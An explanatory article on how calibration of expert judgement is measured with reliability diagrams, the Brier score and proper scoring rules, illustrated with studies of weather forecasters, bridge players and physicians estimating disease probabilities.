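# How experts calibrate their judgement through outcomes, peer scrutiny and delayed feedback

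## What calibration means and how a judgement can be checked

Physicians, weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and reviewers of scientific papers all make judgements before anyone knows the answer. Some attach a probability, but many say only that something is likely, or act as if it were. Researchers have long studied how far to trust these experts' confidence. Meteorologists were arguing about how to score forecasts around 1900, and psychologists have studied the same problem in laboratories since about 1960. The two groups ended up with nearly the same measures under different names.

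The central measure is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Zhu and colleagues, 1989) uses the standard example of a weather forecaster who says on 1,000 different days that the chance of rain is 70%. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 700 of those days. If it rains on fewer, the forecaster is overconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 80% to each of a set of claims. The person is overconfident if only 70% of the claims prove true and underconfident if 95% do.

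Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, not of a single one. If someone gives a proposition a 70% chance and it turns out to be false, this does not show that they made an error, because they left a 30% chance of that outcome. But if they give 70% to thousands of independent propositions and only a small minority turn out to be true, their judgements are clearly miscalibrated.

When people's confidence doesn't match their accuracy, they are usually overconfident. In a 1977 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, summarised by Yates and colleagues, participants were on average 72.4% certain of their answers to general-knowledge questions but got 63.8% right. Some researchers hold that such gaps are partly a statistical artefact.

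A person can be well calibrated and still be of little use. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. That 30% is the base rate, the frequency of the event across all the cases judged. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. Forecasting researchers call this resolution.

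### Reading a reliability diagram

A single graph shows both qualities. Meteorologists call it a reliability diagram, and psychologists call it a calibration curve. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe how to draw it. The researcher collects many probability judgements about propositions whose truth is known or soon will be, and sorts them into bands, such as 60% to 69%. For each band, the researcher calculates the share of propositions that proved true. Each band is then plotted as one point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.

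Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal marks a band in which events happened less often than the judge said they would. If people choose an answer and then rate their confidence in it from 50% upwards, such points mean overconfidence. On a scale from 0 to 100%, overconfidence usually makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, because events rated near-certain happen less often than predicted and events rated near-impossible happen more often. A curve that lies below the diagonal along its whole length instead means that the judge habitually overstates the chance of the event.

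Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave the numbers for an early diagram of this kind, based on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecast probability was under 20%, it rained 7% of the time. In the next three bands, it rained 10%, 29% and 40% of the time, and in the top band, 80% and over, it rained only half the time. Rain was more frequent in each higher band, so the forecasts discriminated between wet and dry periods, but the probabilities did not match how often it rained. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, recommended adjusting them.

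A horizontal line at the base rate shows discrimination directly. The further the points lie above or below that line, the better the judge separated the cases. The number of judgements behind each point also matters. The Chinese participants in the study by Yates and colleagues stated 100% certainty for 47.7% of their answers, so a single point represents nearly half the data. About 83% of those answers were correct.

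Calibration estimates based on few predictions are unreliable. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 80% to each of fifty events, about forty should happen, but chance alone will produce thirty-five or fewer roughly 6% of the time. A preprint on teaching calibration, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), notes that trainers often need 100 or more judgements from a person before they can estimate their miscalibration. Few experts outside weather forecasting make 100 comparable, checkable predictions in a year.

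### The Brier score and its parts

A diagram is awkward for comparing people, and researchers mostly want a single number. The usual choice is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the probability stated for a case, y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of cases. Zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst. (Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his scale ran from 0 to 2, and older figures need halving.)

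In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms, and this split connects it to the diagram:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

When forecasts share the same probability f and the event follows them with frequency o, their average squared error is (f − o)² + o(1 − o). The first part, (f − o)², is the squared distance from the diagonal, and its average over all forecasts is the reliability term. Despite its name, the reliability term measures error, so lower is better. The second part, o(1 − o), is scatter that no single probability could remove. Its average over all forecasts equals the uncertainty term minus the resolution term. The uncertainty term is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate. The resolution term is the average squared distance between o and b, and it measures discrimination.

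Suppose a forecaster says 80% fifty times and the event happens in 35 of those cases, then says 20% fifty times and the event happens in 15. The observed frequencies are 70% and 30%. Each differs from the forecast by 0.1, so reliability is 0.01. The base rate is 50 in 100, and each observed frequency differs from it by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

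Three other people judge the same hundred cases. The first sorts them in the same way but says 70% and 30%. The second also sorts them in the same way but says 100% and 0%. The third says 50% for every case.

| Forecaster | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% or 20% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Says 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
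| Says 100% or 0% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The person who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated here and scores 0.25, although their forecasts give no information. The person who always claims certainty knows as much as the two at the top of the table but scores worse than the person who always says 50%.

A forecaster can move from 80% and 20% to 70% and 30% by checking the past record, without learning anything new about the cases. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in forecast verification, make the general point that a statistical correction can always repair reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. Better discrimination requires better information or better use of it.

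People can also correct themselves in this way. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They first practised with the right answer shown after each image, then saw the predictions of an image classifier that was correct 94% of the time, and finally worked alone. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system. That group's reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the term hardly changed in the groups that saw more confident probabilities or only yes-or-no predictions. Discrimination improved slightly in the first group, but not credibly more than in the others, so its members seem to have learned mainly to make less extreme judgements.

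Groups with similar scores can likewise have different strengths. Yates and colleagues asked 62 people in Beijing, most of them psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan the same 29 general-knowledge questions. The pooled Brier scores were almost identical, 0.226 and 0.220. The Beijing group was more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.029 against 0.014, but it was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with a resolution of 0.021 against 0.013.

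Comparing scores across different sets of cases is riskier, because the uncertainty term depends only on the cases. If an event has a base rate of 10%, someone who predicts 10% every time scores 0.09 without any skill, which is better than the 0.22 of the forecaster in the example. Brier scores therefore cannot be used to rank a physician who predicts a rare complication against an analyst who predicts close elections. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns medical researchers against comparing scores across different sets of cases and against reading a low score as proof of good calibration.

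### Why honest probabilities score best

When Brier proposed his score, he worried that forecasters who knew how they would be graded might focus on the grading instead of the weather, and he wrote of them "hedging" or "playing the system". Some scoring methods encourage this. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. Stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Stating 100% gives a penalty of 0 when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.30, so the forecaster gets a better score by exaggerating.

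Squaring the difference removes the temptation. If a person believes the probability is q and states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. In the rain example, the expected score is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.22 for 80% and 0.30 for 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honesty gives the best expected score. According to the historical review in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy defined the idea in 1968, with the logarithmic and spherical scores as further examples. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty from the Brier score to proper scores in general.

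A proper scoring rule may not improve calibration, mainly because it rewards people for reporting what they believe, and an overconfident person sincerely believes the wrong number. The penalty for small misstatements is also slight, since misstating a belief by ten percentage points worsens the score by only 0.01 on average. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* cites earlier experiments in which proper scoring rules failed to improve calibration.

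### Outcomes, peers and later evidence

Only a comparison with outcomes measures calibration directly. It requires propositions clear enough to verify, a record of what the expert said at the time, and a good number of cases. The form of the feedback also matters. Outcome feedback tells experts what happened in the case they have just judged, while performance feedback tells them how their past judgements scored, for example that their 90% claims came true 70% of the time. The earlier experiments reviewed in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* found no gain in calibration from outcome feedback alone. This makes sense because a single yes-or-no outcome is very little evidence about whether 80% should have been 70%. Most calibration training has instead combined instruction with personal performance feedback. Outcomes can also mislead when experts see them for only some cases, often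 because of their own decisions. This is called selective feedback. For instance, a manager sees how the people she hired turned out but seldom hears about the applicants she rejected.

Peer scrutiny, in which other competent people examine a judgement, does not depend on knowing the outcome. While there is still time to change a forecast, a colleague can notice that it ignores the base rate, counts one source twice, or leaves out an obvious alternative. In adversarial review, a stricter variant, the reviewer's task is to find what is wrong. But agreement among peers does not measure accuracy. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, even eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour but has no success in prediction. Other astrologers might well approve of the reasoning.

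Delayed feedback comes from returning to a judgement months or years later. This is the only way to learn the outcome of a long-range forecast. In other fields, an early result is available but incomplete. The emergency physicians whom Larrick and Feiler describe, for example, see the immediate effect of a treatment but miss most of its long-term consequences. A later check can reveal those consequences, but it comes too late to help in the case at hand. It is also often hard to interpret, because by then other doctors' treatment and the patient's own behaviour have affected the result.

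### When experience produces skill

Whether experts can trust trained intuition, without working through the numbers each time, divided two schools of psychology for decades. Klein studied the commanders of firefighting companies. He found that they usually considered a single course of action, ran it through in their minds, and adopted it if it seemed to work. Kahneman's formative experience was the opposite. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army he assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, and the feeling of insight in each new case survived the news. (This was performance feedback, and it left his confidence intact.)

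The schools also used different checks. Klein's colleagues mostly identified experts by peer judgement. For example, a commander counts as an expert if others in the company say the fire would have spread less with him in charge. Kahneman's side compared professionals with statistical formulas that predicted the same outcomes from a few variables, and the formulas usually did at least as well. Both findings can be true of the same person, since an experienced clinician may predict better than a novice but worse than a formula.

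The two men worked on their differences for several years, expecting to disagree on many points. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that they mostly converged, and they gave the article the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They treat skilled intuition as recognition. A situation offers a cue, and the cue calls up something that the expert has learned. Two conditions follow from this:

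- The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, that is, stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, through prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

Buildings about to collapse in a fire tend to give early signs, and so do infants with a developing infection. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units have spotted such infections before blood tests came back positive, without at first being able to explain how. Share prices lack reliable public cues of this kind, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's rise, the price would already reflect it. Practice therefore can't teach traders to find such a cue. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good play raises the chance of winning even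 though any one hand can go badly.

Confidence is not one of the conditions. Kahneman and Klein hold that people cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition came from learned cues or a mental shortcut, and that thin but consistent evidence can produce strong conviction. The problem is worst when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others. A financial analyst, for example, may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Such professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term work, but feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

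The conditions are hard to apply. Kahneman and Klein infer that the environment for long-range political forecasting is unpredictable partly from the finding that experts did no better than newspaper readers. That inference may be correct, but it is nearly circular, and it helps little with a new field whose experts nobody has tested. The conditions also bear more on discrimination than on calibration. A nurse may reliably recognise sick infants without knowing whether she is right 70% or 95% of the time when she says she is "almost certain".

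The psychologist Robin Hogarth's earlier distinction between kind and wicked learning environments makes the condition about feedback more precise. In a kind environment feedback is quick, clear and accurate, as it is for a weather forecaster who learns within a day whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler call an environment wicked when feedback is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. Kahneman and Klein reserve the word for environments where people learn the wrong lesson from experience. They retell Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician with a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected the people he examined. Every outcome supported his hunches, so a calibration curve drawn from his cases would have looked excellent.

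Most wicked environments are more ordinary than that. Larrick and Feiler describe retail managers who estimate demand from past sales. A manager with leftover stock can see exactly how far the estimate was too high, but one who sells everything knows only that it was too low. In an experiment by Feiler, Tong and Larrick, people in this position came to underestimate average demand even though they were trained in the principles and paid for accuracy.

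Feedback improves judgement only when there is a pattern to learn. A person who guesses coin flips gets an immediate, clear answer each time and never improves. When feedback on their own cases is poor, experts can sometimes learn from other sources. Medical students start from the findings of thousands of earlier studies, and pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators, where mistakes injure no one and the result is clear at once. Someone has to keep testing what the profession believes, or it can pass on mistakes, as physicians did when they taught one another bloodletting for centuries.

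## Weather forecasters and daily outcomes

In 1965, after several years of trials, the US National Weather Service began adding probabilities of rain and snow to its public forecasts across the country. Some forecasters and some of the public resisted at first. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who split the Brier score into three terms, and Robert Winkler, of Indiana University, wrote *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (1973). They believed that meteorology was still the only field that regularly issued probability forecasts to the public, and they saw the Weather Service as a rare chance to study experts who stated probabilities every day as part of their job.

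### What a 30% chance of rain means

The forecast gives the probability that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation (about a quarter of a millimetre) will fall at a given point in the forecast area within a 12-hour period. Officially, this is the average probability across all points in the area, but forecasters usually assume that the probability is the same everywhere. The reading at one official rain gauge counts as the outcome. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, describe day-shift forecasters who gave probabilities for tonight, tomorrow and tomorrow night. These forecasters could learn the first result the next morning and the last within about two days.

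Forecasters also accumulate cases quickly. They rotated between public forecasting and other duties, and in the Denver office each worked a little over 30 public shifts in about seven months. Each shift's forecast covered three periods, so at that rate a forecaster gave roughly 150 rain probabilities a year for a single city.

Some of the public misread the forecast as the chance of rain somewhere in the area, which is usually higher than the chance at one point. Forecasters also differed over what counted as precipitation. In 1972 Murphy and Winkler surveyed the Weather Service's forecasters and received 689 replies to 1,015 questionnaires. Many forecasters preferred their own definition and often used it, for example when they expected only a trace of rain. A forecaster who counts a trace as rain will seem to overstate the chance of rain, even with perfect judgement of the weather.

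### How closely the forecasts match the rain

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from routine and experimental forecasts that weather forecasters can state reliable probabilities. The forecasts were also informative. Bickel and Kim (2008) report in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* that Murphy and Winkler found a skill score of about 31% across all lead times (the time between the forecast and the weather), meaning that the forecasts' Brier score was about 31% lower than if the forecasters had stated the base rate every time.

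Three decades later, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) made a much larger comparison in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*. Every evening from November 2008 to October 2010, they recorded the forecasts on the websites of the Weather Service and two commercial providers, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather. They matched the forecasts with rainfall records from 734 stations and obtained 12.8 million pairs of forecasts and outcomes.

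They judged calibration strictly, using a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram that would contain 99% of the results of a perfectly calibrated forecaster. With samples this large, the band is very narrow. For 20,000 forecasts of 50%, it extends less than one percentage point either side of the diagonal. Most of the Weather Service's warm-season forecasts fell outside the band. Of the one-day forecasts, only those of 10% and 90% fell inside, although those of 20% and 30% came very close.

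The errors were mostly small, and some had little to do with judgement. The Weather Service published probabilities in steps of ten points, and adding five points to its one-day forecasts between 40% and 80% would have brought them closer to the observed frequencies. The Service also showed no number when the probability was zero, and usually none when it was 10%. Bickel and colleagues counted these blanks as 0% because they thought most users would do the same, which lowered the average forecast. For example, three days ahead in the warm season, the average forecast was 15.8%, but it rained in 21.9% of the periods. Even so, the gain from discrimination was about ten times the penalty for miscalibration.

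Rain is harder to predict at longer lead times, but a forecaster can stay calibrated by forecasting the base rate. The Weather Service's forecasts roughly followed this pattern over the three days the study covered. Their resolution fell steadily, while the reliability term, which measures miscalibration, stayed small. The Weather Channel's skill also fell gradually at first, but its eight- and nine-day forecasts did worse than the base rate.

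| Days ahead | Weather Service, Oct–Mar | Weather Channel, Oct–Mar | Weather Service, Apr–Sep | Weather Channel, Apr–Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9% | 42.0% | 35.8% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 40.9% | 36.9% | 29.5% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 32.9% | 26.9% | 22.3% | 19.9% |
| 6 | – | 11.7% | – | 10.2% |
| 7 | – | 5.6% | – | 3.8% |
| 8 | – | −4.1% | – | −9.3% |
| 9 | – | −8.0% | – | −14.7% |

The skill scores in the table slightly favour the Weather Service in the western states because The Weather Channel had to forecast up to three hours further ahead there. In the Northeast, both providers forecast the same hours from the same distance, and the Weather Service still scored higher. CustomWeather is harder to compare because its forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12. Its skill was positive up to six days ahead and negative from the seventh day on.

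### Where the commercial forecasts went wrong

The earlier study by Bickel and Kim examined The Weather Channel in more detail, using 169,163 forecasts collected for 42 US cities between November 2004 and January 2006, at lead times from the same day to nine days. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, but low ones were not. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did nearly 5,000 times, it rained only 5.5% of the time.

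Bickel and Kim suspect that editing software distorted The Weather Channel's probabilities. Forecasters edited the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than setting the probability themselves. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would match the new description. It counted any probability up to 29% as a dry forecast and seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent. A forecaster could therefore have judged the weather well and still published a poor probability.

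Forecasters rarely edited forecasts for more than six days ahead, so the public mostly saw the computer system's output. In its eight-day forecasts, the system gave a 60% chance of rain about a quarter of the time and a 50% chance less than 1% of the time. A 60% chance was hard to justify that far ahead. In the nine-day forecasts, it rained only 12% to 32% of the time, depending on the probability stated.

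### When the audience matters more than the score

The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Bickel and colleagues report that the company thought viewers would take 50% as an admission that it did not know. In fact, a 50% forecast is informative where it rains in about 22% of periods, because it more than doubles the usual chance. But a broadcaster that needs its viewers' confidence has a reason to publish 40% or 60% instead, even if its forecasters believe 50%. Better feedback would not remove that reason, because everyone involved could already see whether it had rained.

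The first study, published in December 2008, also gave The Weather Channel an independent check of its past forecasts. Its authors had worked closely with a meteorologist at the company. The gap at 50% remained in the second data set, which ran until October 2010.

Could a commercial motive also explain the inflated 20% forecasts? Viewers caught without an umbrella probably complain more than viewers who carried one for nothing. Suppose a provider believes the chance of rain is q, publishes p, and counts a squared error on a wet day w times as heavily as one on a dry day. Its expected penalty is

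wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is lowest at p = wq / (wq + 1 − q). If w is 4.3, a provider that believes 5.5% does best to publish 20%, which is the discrepancy that Bickel and Kim found.

The rest of their data do not fit this explanation. With the same weighting, a provider that believed the chance of rain was 50% would publish 81%, but The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts of 40% and above were mostly accurate. A software fault that affected only dry forecasts would fit better, as would a fear of complaints that applied only to days described as dry. The forecasts alone are not enough to tell which of these two explanations is right.

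*Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) summarises a survey of the Weather Service in which about half of the forecasters said they were influenced by how they thought the public read the forecasts. Some moved their probabilities towards a plain yes or no, while others moved them towards the base rate. Because these changes are in opposite directions, a reliability diagram that pools all the forecasters could hide part of the distortion.

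### What might explain the good calibration

Rain forecasters get quick and unambiguous outcomes, judge many similar cases, see computer guidance before they issue a forecast, and work for employers who score their forecasts. Any of these could help their calibration, but how much each one contributes cannot be determined from ordinary forecasting records.

Between December 1972 and March 1973, Murphy and Winkler tested the effect of guidance on nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle. The guidance came from a system called PEATMOS, which combined a numerical model of the atmosphere with statistics on how often rain had followed each kind of model output. The forecasters first studied all their other information and wrote down a probability. They then looked at the PEATMOS figure and gave a final probability.

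When the PEATMOS guidance differed from a forecaster's first probability, the forecaster moved on average only about a fifth of the way towards it. Forecasters' scores were almost identical before and after they saw the guidance. PEATMOS did slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and worse in Seattle, where it gave an average probability of rain of 43%, compared with the forecasters' 35%. The forecasters also seemed better calibrated than PEATMOS in Seattle and worse calibrated in Great Falls, although many of the observed frequencies were based on few cases.

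Murphy and Winkler caution that the design probably understated the influence of guidance, because the forecasters saw it only after they had formed a view. Mountains and other local features also affect rain at these places, and PEATMOS did not yet handle them well. The experiment shows that these forecasters did not owe their scores to a last-minute look at PEATMOS, but it cannot show how they would have done without any computer output. Later records can't settle this either, because *Forty Years of NWS Forecasts* (Huntemann, Rudack and Ruth, 2015) reports that the Weather Service had by then issued statistical guidance for nearly four decades.

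The Weather Channel's unedited long-range forecasts were poorly calibrated, which shows that guidance alone is not enough for good calibration. Bickel and Kim conclude that the channel's human forecasters added considerable skill at shorter range. The comparison is imperfect because the humans worked on the easier forecasts. But a longer lead time should mainly reduce discrimination, and the long-range forecasts were also less well calibrated.

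There is less evidence on routine scoring. Murphy and Winkler cite a 1967 Weather Bureau memorandum about using a regional "verification printout" to improve rain forecasts, so at least one region seems to have given its forecasters performance feedback within two years of the national launch. None of these studies compared forecasters who received their scores with others who did not, so they cannot separate the effect of scoring from the effect of seeing so many outcomes.

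Like weather forecasters, bridge players learn outcomes promptly, but they have no computer guidance. In this card game, two partnerships bid, and the winning side commits to taking a certain number of tricks, called its contract. For *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren had expert and amateur players state the probability that the contract would succeed, after the bidding and before the play. The experts were close to perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident.

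Both groups of bridge players learned within minutes whether the contract had succeeded, so quick and clear outcomes cannot be enough by themselves for good calibration. The experts had presumably played many more hands and understood them better, and the comparison does not separate practice from ability. It does suggest that people can become well calibrated without formally recording their probabilities, although bridge scoring penalises players who fail to make the contracts they bid.

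There is also a theoretical reason to think that the speed of outcomes matters. A forecaster who starts the winter expecting too little rain can notice the error after a few weeks if results arrive daily, and raise her later forecasts. If all the results arrive in spring, the same error affects every forecast, and averaging over a large number of cases will not remove it. Many of the physicians in the next section learn outcomes too late to make such corrections, or never learn them.

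### The same forecasters on unfamiliar questions

If daily practice teaches forecasters a general skill in using probabilities, they should also do well on new kinds of questions. Murphy and Winkler asked two groups of forecasters new questions about the weather and got mixed results.

Four experienced forecasters in Denver predicted high and low temperatures from August 1972 to March 1973. They were used to forecasting temperature but not to giving probabilities for it. Two of them chose ranges that they thought had a 50% or 75% chance of containing the actual temperature. They first chose a midpoint that they thought the temperature was equally likely to be above or below, then found the limits of each range through further even-odds judgements. The other two chose a midpoint in the same way, but were given ranges 5°F and 9°F wide and stated the probability that each would contain the actual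 temperature.

| Task | Forecasts | Average stated probability | Temperature fell in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a range with a 50% chance | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Choose a range with a 75% chance | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| State the probability of a 5°F range | 122 | 60% | 46% |
| State the probability of a 9°F range | 122 | 80% | 66% |

The forecasters who chose the ranges were close to calibrated, and their deviations from perfect calibration could easily be due to chance. The two who stated probabilities were overconfident by about 14 percentage points. All four worked in the same office, dealt with the same kind of weather and received similar instructions. The difference may come from the form of the question or from the forecasters themselves, because each method had only two forecasters and nobody tried both. Murphy and Winkler point out that even the overconfident pair did better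 than participants in many other experiments, most of whom knew little about the subjects they were judging.

That winter, 14 forecasters in St Louis answered a question that seemed closer to their daily work. On 770 occasions they gave the usual average probability of rain for the metropolitan area, separate probabilities for five rain gauges, the share of the area they expected to get rain, and the probability of rain anywhere in the area. Their first three answers agreed well. The average probability for the area matched the average of the five gauges exactly in 86% of cases, and it matched the expected share of the area, which should be the same number, in 93%.

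Rain anywhere in the area must be at least as likely as rain at the wettest gauge, and is usually more likely. On 59 occasions the forecasters gave it a lower probability, which cannot be right. On another 685, or 89% of the total, they gave it the same probability, which would be right only if any rain in the area were certain to reach that gauge. Murphy and Winkler had not yet received the rainfall records, so they could test the forecasts for consistency but not for calibration. The test still revealed a misunderstanding that years of daily outcomes had not corrected. Readings from the official gauge could not have corrected it, because a dry gauge does not show whether rain fell elsewhere in the city.

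Both experiments tested the forecasters only within meteorology. The evidence on transfer between more distant tasks comes from laboratory training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people to state calibrated probabilities and then gave them other probability tasks. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment, with only three training sessions, produced the same pattern. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training, and the researchers could not explain why.

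## Physicians and missing outcomes

A physician who suspects pneumonia makes a judgement like a rain forecast, but she may never learn whether it was right. If she sends a coughing patient home and the patient does not come back, the patient may have recovered, gone to another hospital, or had a different illness that cleared up by itself. Physicians also decide whom to test and treat, so their decisions affect the outcomes they see.

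### Estimating the chance of pneumonia

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981, reprinted 2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, studied physicians at an outpatient clinic as they treated patients who might have pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability that their patients had the disease. But they responded to differences in how informative each symptom's presence or absence was, and they appeared to use base rates correctly.

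The physicians therefore tended to give higher probabilities to patients with more telling symptoms, which is much of what discrimination requires. Their probabilities were too high overall. A statistical correction could lower them, but only after someone had recorded the probabilities and found out which patients had pneumonia.

The physicians may have used absent symptoms less well than this suggests. Two years later, Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead reported in *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* that physicians misused normal findings, such as the absence of a symptom, when managing patients with acute cough. The paper suggests that people find it hard to reason about absent problems, that patients talk mostly about what is wrong, and that confusing terminology hides the value of a normal result.

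Later surveys also found that physicians overestimate the probability of disease. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan and colleagues described four patients to physicians in training (residents), fully trained physicians (attendings), nurse practitioners and physician assistants. One patient was a healthy 35-year-old smoker with five days of cough, fever and breathlessness, and another was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors for breast cancer. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. Every group gave estimates above the range the researchers had drawn from the scientific literature.

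Attending physicians came closest to that range, but AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*, a radiology news report, shows that they were still far off.

| Judgement | Attending physicians' estimate | Range from research |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia after a positive X-ray | 95% | 46–65% |
| Pneumonia after a negative X-ray | 50% | 10–19% |
| Breast cancer after a positive mammogram | 50% | 3–9% |

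The errors can be much larger for rare diseases. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a survey of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, the median estimated probability of breast cancer before any test was 10%, compared with 0.2% in the research literature. For cervical cancer, the figures were 5% and 0.01%. The physicians had practised for nearly 17 years on average.

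Physicians can overestimate how many patients have a disease and still underestimate how ill some of them will become. Physician's Weekly's *Clinicians tend to underestimate severe pneumonia risk, study finds* describes a study in which clinicians judged how ill children with pneumonia would become. They classified 433 children as moderate cases, and 53.1% of them developed severe or very severe disease. Of the 242 children who developed severe disease, clinicians had first rated 73.6% as moderate. More experienced clinicians were slightly better at telling milder cases from more severe ones.

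No test for pneumonia is definitive, according to *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia* (2023), so even a careful comparison with outcomes is uncertain here. If researchers count the X-ray as the truth, physicians will seem to overestimate pneumonia more than they do when X-rays miss cases, and less than they do when X-rays show pneumonia in patients who don't have it.

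### Misjudgement or caution

A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does less harm. A physician who puts the chance of pneumonia at 80% may therefore mean that the patient needs treatment, whatever the exact probability. If so, the high estimates reflect caution as well as how likely physicians think pneumonia is.

*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (2024) makes this case for three of the four patients in the survey by Morgan and colleagues. It leaves out the fourth, a man with a possible urinary infection, because of doubts about the accuracy of the survey data. For the others, it calculates how many times worse a missed disease would have to be than unnecessary treatment to account for the answers. The ratios are 15.8 for pneumonia, 16.7 for breast cancer and 21.4 for coronary artery disease. Earlier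 research on how physicians weigh over- and undertreatment of pneumonia implies a similar ratio, 14.7. The paper concludes that a blunt survey question may have produced the inflated numbers.

The agreement between 15.8 and 14.7 makes the ratio a plausible description of physicians' attitudes. But they may not have had the costs in mind when they wrote down a probability, since estimates that were too high for some other reason could yield a similar ratio.

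A rough test is to compare two answers about the same disease. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so 50% is odds of 1 and 95% is odds of 19. Under the weighted squared error from the rain example, a physician who counts errors on sick patients *w* times as heavily as errors on healthy ones minimizes that error by multiplying the true odds by *w*. The attending physicians' answers for pneumonia imply a *w* of about 10 to 22 after a positive X-ray and about 4 to 9 after a negative one, depending on where in the research range the true probability lies.

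If caution were the whole explanation, the same *w* should fit both answers. The two ranges narrowly miss overlapping. If the physicians had said 94% instead of 95% after the positive X-ray, a *w* of 9 would have fitted both answers. The answers are therefore very weak evidence against the caution explanation.

The Istanbul survey is harder to explain this way. An answer of 5% for a disease whose true probability was 0.01% implies a *w* of more than 500, against about 55 for breast cancer in the same survey. It seems more likely that the physicians had little sense of such small probabilities. Someone who means only that cancer is unlikely may write 5% without thinking about the difference between one patient in twenty and one in ten thousand.

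Physicians can also express caution better by lowering the threshold at which they treat than by inflating the probability of disease. If missing a disease is 15.8 times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 15.8), or about 6%. A physician who believes the probability is 10% can report that figure and still treat. Inflating the probability as well counts the harm of a miss twice. With the same ratio, a patient whose true probability is 2% would get an inflated estimate of 24% and be treated, although 2% is well below the threshold.

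Christensen-Szalanski reports in *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment* that most physicians seemed to have a threshold probability of pneumonia above which they acted as though the patient had the disease. This threshold varied widely among physicians, so two who agreed about a patient's risk could still manage the patient differently.

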